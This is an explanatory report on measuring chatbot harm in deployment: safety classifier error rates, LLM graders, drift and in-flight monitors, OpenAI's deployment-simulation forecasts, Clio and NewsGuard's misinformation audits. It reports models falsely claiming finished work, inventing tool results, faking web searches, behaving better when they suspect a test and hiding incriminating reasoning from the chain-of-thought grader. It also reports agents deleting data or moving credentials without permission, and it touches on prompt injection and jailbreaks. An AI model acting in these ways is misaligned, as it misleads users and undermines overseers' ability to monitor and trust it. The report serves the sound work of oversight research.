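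*TRACE* (2026) reports error rates for 18 classifiers. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced ones, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. If those rates held in ordinary traffic where one message in 1,000 is harmful, about 99% of the messages it flagged would be safe. The classifiers did worst against attacks that encrypt the instruction.

A classifier's error rates in one setting are a poor guide to its error rates in another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an agent will read. For the shop, an injection might be a line in a customer's email telling the assistant to refund every order. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about as much harmless material in both tests. The ShieldGemma classifiers wrongly flagged a lot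 of safe content in *TRACE*, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) a ShieldGemma model blocked only 1.3% of harmless clinical questions.

A classifier running in a live product produces a count of flags, whereas running it on a labelled test set produces a test score. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns against confusing such a score with a rate in production. The filter in that study caught 69% of violations, and 73% of its blocks were correct, but these figures come from a small set of examples that the filter's own developers wrote to be difficult.

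### Why a count of blocked requests is not a risk level

Companies can easily count the requests their filters block, but that count can be a misleading measure of danger, as the table shows. The table assumes that the shop's assistant receives a million messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that the filter blocks 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

| What happens | Messages blocked | Harmful messages let through |
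|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | 10,890 | 100 |
| Usage doubles | 21,780 | 200 |
| Someone sends an old jailbreak 10,000 times and the filter blocks every copy | 20,890 | 100 |
| The shop loosens the filter, which now blocks 80% of harmful and 0.2% of harmless messages | 2,798 | 200 |
| Attackers adopt a new jailbreak, and the filter now blocks only 40% of harmful messages | 10,390 | 600 |

The number of blocked messages falls slightly during the new jailbreak, which is the worst of these events. The old jailbreak nearly doubles that number, even though no additional harmful messages get through.

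Both the choice of filter and its settings affect what gets blocked. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions, but ShieldGemma blocked 80% fewer harmless questions than Llama Guard, which blocked 6.4% of them. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose setting, and in *RealGuard* (2026) switching between them changed its scores by as much as 15 points, up on some measures and down on others.

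Even the right-hand column isn't a count of harms, because the assistant may refuse a message that the filter let through. Estimating harm requires looking at the assistant's replies, including replies to messages that weren't flagged.

### Language models as graders

The most flexible tool for the shop's question is a language model that reads a conversation and grades it against written criteria, which can include the shop's refund policy. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the typical cost at $0.01 to $0.10 per grade, so the shop's sample would cost $100 to $1,000 a month.

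The result is the share of sampled conversations that the grader flags, which is close to a harm rate but includes the grader's mistakes. The software can also introduce errors, because a Langfuse grader receives one recorded step and doesn't automatically load the others. If the assistant says it has issued a refund but the refund failed in a separate step, the grader can't detect the failure unless the shop's software copies the refund's result into the record being graded.

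Changes to the grader can also look like changes in the assistant. When a Langfuse user updates a project's default model, every grader that relies on the default switches to the new one. The harm rate might then jump even though the assistant is behaving as before. The shop can avoid this by assigning each grader a fixed model. If it has to change the model, it can use Langfuse to regrade old conversations with the new one, which gives it a comparable baseline.

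Langfuse says that strong models agree with people 80–90% of the time on many qualities. But agreement is the wrong measure for rare harms, because a grader can agree with people on most items and still mislabel every harmful one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a grader matched the author's safety labels on 72% of 54 items but mislabeled all 11 that the author had marked as risky. A grader that answered "no risk" every time would have matched 80%. The grader was a small model and only one person supplied the labels, so this isn't evidence about the best graders.

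*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports better results. On a balanced sample of 80 examples, two language models agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. A grader's performance also seems to depend on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that graders are better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. False statements about customers' refund rights are arguably closer to unsafe advice of this kind.

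### Checking by hand and estimating a rate

Graders don't all err in the same direction. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 graded replies and found that the grader had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. (The paper describes this as missing 1 in 10 violations, but 26 is about 10% of all the replies and 13% of the harmful ones.) In *SARSteer* (2025), a check of 500 replies found that the grader had missed 3 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. It rated 45% of the replies harmful, while people rated 37% harmful.

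Graders can also fail to return a grade. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, reports that one grader's built-in safety filter often blocked it from grading, disproportionately on cases that were violations. Software that counts a missing grade as "safe" would miss those violations.

So the shop has to check its own grader on its own traffic. Say the grader flags 180 of the 10,000 sampled conversations. Staff read all 180 and confirm 120. They also read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the 9,820 that the grader didn't flag, and find 3 harmful ones. The estimated harm rate is

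(120 + 9,820 × 3/1,000) / 10,000 ≈ 1.5%

The second term, the harm that the grader missed, is the uncertain one. Finding 3 cases in 1,000 unflagged conversations is compatible with a true rate of 0.06% to 0.87% among all unflagged conversations, which puts the overall harm rate between about 1.3% and 2.1%. If the baseline, measured the same way, was 1.2%, the shop can't yet conclude that anything has changed. Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow the range much more than grading more conversations by machine.

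Reading the conversations takes about 39 hours a month at two minutes each. This is probably the step companies are most tempted to skip, but without it the shop has only the grader's flag rate.

### Comparing with the baseline

Drift detectors, such as the widely used open-source Python library Evidently, compare recent data with earlier data without needing labels. Evidently AI's *What is data drift in ML* describes how they do this using statistical tests or measures of distance between the two. For text, the software first converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It can then measure the distance between the average old message and the average new one, or train a classifier to tell old messages from new, which works only if the messages have changed.

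A drift detector outputs a measure of difference or an alert. Harmless drift can trigger it, for instance when the shop starts selling garden furniture and customers ask about it. Evidently AI calls drift a proxy for when the true quality is unknown, and cautions that statistical tests become oversensitive on large datasets. A detector that checks only the questions will also miss the problem if the assistant starts giving wrong answers to the same questions.

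A detector can get closer to safety by watching a classifier's scores instead of the raw text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the most recent scores, for instance the last 100, with a frozen baseline. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_baseline(x)|

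F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 5% of baseline messages and 30% of recent ones scored above 0.8, D is at least 0.25. Across 800 runs with four classifiers and five types of shift, the monitor detected 87% of the shifts. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 messages on average.

That speed was measured on an easy test, in which the baseline consisted of harmless prompts and the shifted streams were mostly harmful ones. In the shop's traffic, a rise in harmful messages from 0.1% to 0.2% would add only one harmful message per ten windows of 100 messages, far too few to move D noticeably. On more varied traffic, the monitor also gave 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

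With an attack test suite, the tester sends the same set of prompts to the system on a schedule, such as every night and after every update, and records how often the system misbehaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a repeatable test of this kind for harmful traits such as deception and willingness to carry out dangerous requests. In trials on two open-weight models, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Training the models on subtly harmful medical and financial advice shifted their behaviour far more than training them on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, one model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, so the paper recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

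A fixed suite of attack prompts produces a test score that is good for checking updates. The score isn't a harm rate, because testers choose the prompts to provoke failures and real customers rarely send them. The suite also gets out of date as attackers invent new methods. If the shop adds new attacks, it should report their results separately. Otherwise, the score may rise only because the test got harder.

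### Escalation, and alarms during a single reply

Someone has to decide what to do when monitoring software sends an alert. One participant told Rao and colleagues that the plan was unclear once a monitor detected an anomaly. The Australian Government's *Monitor*, part of its guidance on AI systems, includes intervention and incident response in monitoring. Evidently AI recommends checking first for faulty data and then for a harmless explanation, such as a new product. If the problem is real, the options include stopping the model for the affected cases or sending more of them to people. The shop could let the assistant keep answering questions about deliveries while staff take over refunds.

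A monthly estimate comes too late for the customers it counts. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that can interrupt a single reply or conversation while it is still going on. After each step, which may be a word fragment, a step of reasoning or a turn in the conversation, another model gives a score s_t for how safe the output looks so far. The alarm goes off at the first step where

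s_t < λ

The same threshold λ applies at every step. To set it, the developer collects n finished outputs that are known to be safe and counts how many of them, k, would have set off the alarm at a given threshold. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the share of safe outputs that the developer is willing to interrupt. With 199 safe outputs and ε at 5%, at most 9 of them may set off the alarm. The limit holds on average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. A stricter version holds with a chosen high probability, but its threshold is lower, so it catches less.

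Schirmer and colleagues first tried this on mathematics problems, treating a wrong answer as the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and the much weaker Mistral 7B solved 26%. A third model scored each step of their reasoning. The simple threshold kept wrongful interruptions within the limit and flagged wrong answers about halfway through. More complex monitors, which use a separately trained estimator for each step, caught more wrong answers but much later. One of them also exceeded the limit on wrongful interruptions for Mistral when that limit was 5% or 10%.

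The scoring model mattered more than the statistics in the tests on harmful content. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful single replies, where the scoring model had been trained for this task. They always caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving and Llama Guard was the scorer. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the model's confidence in its own words as the score, which takes almost no extra computation. On the mathematics problems, with interruptions of safe outputs limited to about 30%, this caught around half of Mistral's wrong answers, while the separate scoring model caught over 90%.

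Such a monitor judges one output at a time, and it can work well without showing whether harm is rising. Suppose the shop sets ε at 5%, its true harm rate is 1.5% and the monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations. In a month, the monitor would stop 2,400 harmful conversations and interrupt up to 9,850 safe ones. The total number of alarms therefore mostly measures how often the monitor interrupts safe conversations. Schirmer and colleagues use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of safe outputs interrupted, not the chance of wrongly reporting a rise in risk across all traffic.

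The limit on interruptions also assumes that new conversations resemble the calibration sample. If customers or attackers change their behaviour, the 5% limit may no longer hold. The monitor cannot detect this by itself, so the shop would still need to grade a random sample of all conversations, including those with no alarm.

### Few vetted tools, and the cost of using them

The market for monitoring tools is growing quickly, but Rao and colleagues found that practitioners don't know which ones to trust. One workshop participant asked whether third-party tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them. Others said it was often unclear what to measure. Papers in the NIST review describe the same problem, and according to one of them, the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance. Part of the difficulty is that monitoring depends heavily on how a system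 is used. Participants said that teams calculate metrics differently for each product, which makes it hard to build a shared platform. Anthropic's developers also caution that patterns found with Clio, its tool for analysing users' conversations, may not apply to other systems.

Participants also said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They singled out the expense of keeping people involved, the difficulty of hiring experts, and long tasks carried out by agents. A vendor has little reason to build monitoring into a product if customers won't pay extra for it. These remarks come from workshops held in spring 2025 and include no figures for how many organisations have gone without monitoring. Some prices have probably changed since.

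The cost of machine grading doesn't look prohibitive for a fairly common harm, like the shop's 1.5%, but it is much higher for rare harms. Detecting a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% requires grading 185,000 conversations per period, which is nearly every conversation the shop has. At Langfuse's prices, that would cost $1,850 to $18,500 per period, excluding the cost of checking grades by hand.

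## What can developers measure in their own users' conversations?

Unlike the shop, the developer of a popular chatbot has enough conversations to measure fairly rare misbehaviour, and records of how its earlier models behaved. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The researchers measured how often the models misbehaved in 20 different ways, and tested whether those rates could have been forecast before each release.

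### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method is called deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
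4. For each kind on the list, a grader with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Step 5 is what people usually mean by post-deployment monitoring. It measures each model's harm rate with the same grader and instructions, so the rate can be compared with the previous model's.

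One reason to simulate conversations is that models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should therefore have little chance to do so in simulated conversations.

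Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. For the dishonesty categories, it also reads the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table shows selected results, per 100,000 replies.

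| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have done work it hasn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
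| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Praise or help for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Thirteen of the 20 rates rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The combined rate for the eleven kinds of disallowed content rose 29%, from about 242 to 312 per 100,000 replies. The combined rate gives equal weight to a lewd story and advice on violence, so it isn't a risk level, but a developer would want to know that it rose.

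These rates measure how often graders flagged replies, and even small grader errors can distort the lowest ones. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the entire measured rate for extremism or delusions. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

### How good the forecasts were

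The study measures a forecast's error by the factor by which it misses in either direction. If f is the forecast rate and a the actual one,

error = max(f/a, a/f)

so forecasting 5 or 20 when the answer is 10 counts as an error of 2 both times. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers. That seems good enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but not to detect a rise of 20%.

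Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome when some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

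The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's older method, which tests each model on "challenging prompts", real requests that earlier models had handled badly. With nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, there were 27 changes to predict. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and the older method in 7. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older method in 16.

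Three of the older method's six misses were on extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the test score stayed constant and couldn't show that the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted that the rate would fall by a third, but the rate rose by about two thirds.

Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than a forecast of no change from the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score penalises errors on common misbehaviour most heavily, and the simulation's error in one category, fabricated facts, was enough to make its average worse. The simulation was more accurate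 in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but less accurate in 6 of the 9 that changed less, where a forecast of no change is naturally hard to beat.

That pattern is defensible for an early-warning tool, which matters most when something changes. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, and the forecasts missed some important changes. They predicted that encouragement of emotional dependence and reinforcement of delusions would both fall slightly, but the first rose by a factor of 2.5 and the second by about half.

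The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the replayed rate and the real one must come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared the replayed rate with the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, which had run the model through different software from the live product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the software mismatch.

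The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. They made the new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse. It had beaten challenging prompts in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006), but after the corrections it did so in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), and the team no longer describes that result as confirmed.

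The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a replay of that release showed that the audit would have found it beforehand. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The team conclude from this that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times in the sample. One detection of a fairly common problem is weak evidence for that assumption.

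### Rates also change between releases

Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for each category and compared how much a rate varied while a single model was in use with how much it changed from that model to the next. At the median, the variation within one model's deployment was larger. For the biggest movements, above the 75th percentile, the change of model made more difference.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate a developer measures depends more on the week it is measured than on which model is running. Suppose a chatbot's harassment rate drifts between 40 and 70 per 100,000 while the same model is in use. A developer who compares the old model's last week, at 40, with the new model's first week, at 70, will report that the update caused a 75% rise, even if it had no effect. The same drift could just as easily hide a real rise. A single measurement at release, however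 careful, would miss most of this variation.

According to the paper, the comparison is confounded because OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation) and made other adjustments during each deployment. Some of the variation within a deployment therefore comes from changes to the product rather than from users. This hardly weakens the point for monitoring, because users experience the product and not the bare model.

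Chance probably contributes too. The sample for GPT-5.2 was about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or some 27,000 a week. A kind of misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, so a rise from two cases to five would be weak evidence that the rate had changed. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period.

A baseline should cover many weeks so that a developer knows how much rates usually vary from week to week before interpreting a change. By that standard, the rise in harassment from 56 to 63 per 100,000 in the table is unremarkable, but the tripling of invented tool results is harder to dismiss. Replaying the same conversations with the old and new models is a better way to measure the effect of an update. For forecasting, the researchers now suspect that they should have sampled only the most recent conversations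 instead of a longer period.

### Whose conversations are missing

These rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and OpenAI's own employees. They also left out the API, through which other companies build products on the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they could not include conversations with attached files.

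The study covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI said in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of usage. The 20 rates may therefore not apply to most ChatGPT responses.

Some of the gaps could make the published figures understate the risk. A person planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, so rates of help with wrongdoing could well be higher in the excluded traffic. Agents that act through the API can also do damage that isn't possible in a chat window. The published figures don't capture either effect, but the exclusions that protect privacy are still worth having.

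A sample can also miss failures simply because they are very rare. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of containing none. A product that handles a billion conversations a month would still have about 100 such failures in that time. OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate its method can measure in practice is about one in 200,000 messages.

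To catch rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the sampling bias. They add that even this would fail if the danger comes from a new model's ability to do something that users never requested in older conversations. A user in 2025 had little reason to request a task that no model could perform at the time.

### What happened to the series afterwards

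OpenAI has included forecasts from this method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would violate the harassment policy. It called the method experimental and noted that the figure covered the model without its filters and other safeguards, so the real rate should be lower.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000, or 0.0086%, for the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 85% lower than the figure in the card from three months earlier. But the July card also reports that replaying the same kind of traffic with both models showed no significant difference in harassment. Nearly all of the apparent fall must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the conversations sampled.

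According to the July card, the simulation had changed so much since April that checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use would not be fair. OpenAI therefore omitted step 5, the comparison after release, for that model, but promised to make such checks possible for later cards. When a developer changes its simulation, as when it changes its grader, it needs to run the old and new versions on the same data before anyone can compare their results.

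The July card compares simulation with simulation, which is a sensible way to reduce the problem. The comparison showed two statistically significant changes in disallowed content: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be due to chance, because the significance threshold was a lenient 10%, with no correction for testing many categories.

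In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the move from testing models on challenging prompts to measuring how often harmful outputs occur in ordinary traffic, arguing that coaxing a model into a hateful statement matters little if such statements are rare in practice. The argument is reasonable for hateful statements but weak for harms where a single success can be a disaster, which still require adversarial tests.

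### Replaying the work of coding agents

Chat is easier to test because a reply consists only of text. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and changes things as it works. An unreleased model can't safely repeat these actions on live systems, since it might cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original record of the work, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past examples of tool responses and read-only access to some services.

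The test used about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's own employees. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now uses this to compare each new agent with the last. The July system card reported that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data or moving credentials without permission, were more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model, which is a useful check on the simulation. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared the next model with Sol on 54,218 internal tasks. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour at this level of severity or above (0.063%), compared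 with 73 for Sol (0.135%).

The difference is too large to be luck, but it has two other possible explanations. One is that Astra behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, so the simulation is evidently less convincing to newer models than it was to GPT-5.2. When OpenAI dropped every task where either model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

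Flags may also have fallen partly because the grader missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The grader identifies misbehaviour largely from the chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Openly destructive actions would still be visible, so this mainly affects subtler categories like deception and concealed uncertainty, which were among those where flags fell.

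### Can outsiders estimate the same rates?

Researchers outside a company can't replay its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private data.

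Public conversations from WildChat worked better than their age might suggest. In the main study, which used three of the models, predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though people writing prompts in 2023 could not have been trying to elicit it.

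An outsider could use this method to tell that one problem is far more common than another, but not to monitor a trend. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow a margin of a factor of 11 in either direction for 95% of the method's predictions to be right, and most of the changes in the table above are smaller than threefold. Replaying a fixed set of conversations also can't detect changes in users, which may cause much of the variation between releases.

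Outsiders usually can't see the chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

The method is weakest on tasks that involve tools and several steps. In six categories tied to such work, including invented tool results and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with average errors of 3 or 4, and it probably comes from a kind of average that a few very large errors dominate. It is still plausible that errors are larger on these tasks, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

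WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which they can't do with one developer's private data. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ordinary conversations may contain some evidence of serious risks. Or perhaps both scores mostly reflect everyday faults such as overconfidence, in which case neither is much evidence about rare disasters. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the exercise with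 a second judge, but it was also from OpenAI, so the possible bias remains.

### Finding patterns without a list

Apart from its audit step, deployment simulation counts predefined kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's Clio instead derives its categories from the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced Clio in 2024, which gave developers a way to study usage without staff reading people's chats. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model names and describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and a further automated check looks for private information. Analysts see only the groups and their sizes.

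Grouping conversations this way helps with monitoring because it can reveal groups that nobody thought to look for. Clio's developers found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, and the abuse was visible only in the pattern across accounts. But because the groups come from the data, a new run can sort conversations differently, so a growing group might reflect a real trend or only a change in sorting. To track a rate over time, the analyst has to write a fixed definition of the group and apply it to both old and new conversations.

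Later work at Anthropic has done something like this. The company's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses Clio's methods to report repeatedly on the kinds of work people do with its Claude models, which measures exposure. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Sharma, McCain and colleagues in 2026, comes closer to measuring harm. It examines conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's grip on reality or their own judgement. Of 1.5 million conversations, roughly one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Milder and severe cases together became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. However, that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and who leaves ratings, and why, may also have changed.

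### Users in distress

The best-known figures of this kind concern mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

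ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method could change the numbers considerably.

These percentages measure how often people in difficulty turn to ChatGPT, not how often it harms them, and many of those people may be better off for using it. If more lonely people start using the product, the figures will rise even if every reply is excellent. The later publications do report harm rates. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Williams and colleagues found that 5.2 replies per 100,000 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 encouraged unhealthy dependence.

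The October and March figures can't be combined into a reliable failure rate for ChatGPT. The October figure, 10 messages in 100,000 showing possible psychosis or mania, covers all of ChatGPT. The March figure, about 5 replies in 100,000 reinforcing delusions, covers only part of the traffic of one reasoning model. The definitions and graders also differ, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT fails half of the time. The July system card puts disallowed mental-health replies at 0.03% for GPT-5.5, about six times the March figure for delusions, but it used a changed pipeline and possibly a broader category.

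The useful number would be the share of conversations with people in crisis in which the model responds badly, measured the same way every month. OpenAI evidently has the data to calculate this share, but dividing one published figure by another doesn't give it.

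## Are chatbots spreading more misinformation than before?

The best-known answer is yes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, can run this test without access to anyone's conversations. News outlets covered the result, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reported that the rate had doubled.

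The two figures are probably accurate for those two months, but they are weak evidence of a trend. The size of the rise depends heavily on which month serves as the baseline, and part of the rise comes from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

### How NewsGuard runs the audit

According to the method page for NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims spreading online for each round, about politics, health, international affairs or companies. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. With an "innocent" prompt they ask neutrally about the claim, with a "leading" prompt they treat it as true and ask for more detail, and with a "malign actor" prompt they try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting around its safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, and a round with ten or eleven chatbots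 produces 300 or 330 answers.

The analysts then sort the answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. An answer that repeats the false claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

A third of the prompts imitate propagandists, so 35% is not the chance that a curious reader gets a false answer. For example, the overall rate would be 35% if chatbots failed on 15% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mix by pointing out that all three kinds of user exist, but a single rate can't show whether chatbots are misleading more readers or helping more propagandists.

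The average also gives every chatbot equal weight, however many people use it. The technology news site The Decoder reported individual scores for August 2025, which ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, a much less popular product. For the six chatbots that Americans use most, the average would be about 29%. (This assumes that Grok, whose score The Decoder didn't give, did about as well as You.com's assistant, the other one missing.)

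### Three rates from the same answers

In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts, but a year later they answered all of them. A chatbot that declines can't repeat a falsehood, so the share of false responses can rise because the chatbots decline less often.

| Question | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a prompt of this kind produce a falsehood? | 18% | 35% |
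| If the chatbot answers, how often is the answer false? | 26% | 35% |
| How often does the user fail to get a correction? | 49% | 35% |

The first row shows how many falsehoods chatbots produce, and it nearly doubled. The second is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer. In August 2024, 18 of every 69 answers were false, or 26%, so the rise to 35% is an increase of about a third. The third row, which also counts refusals as failures, improved. NewsGuard (2025) gave both the first and third comparisons in its press release. In the headline, it wrote that the "average fail rate doubles", which refers to the first row, but it usually used "fail rate" for the third.

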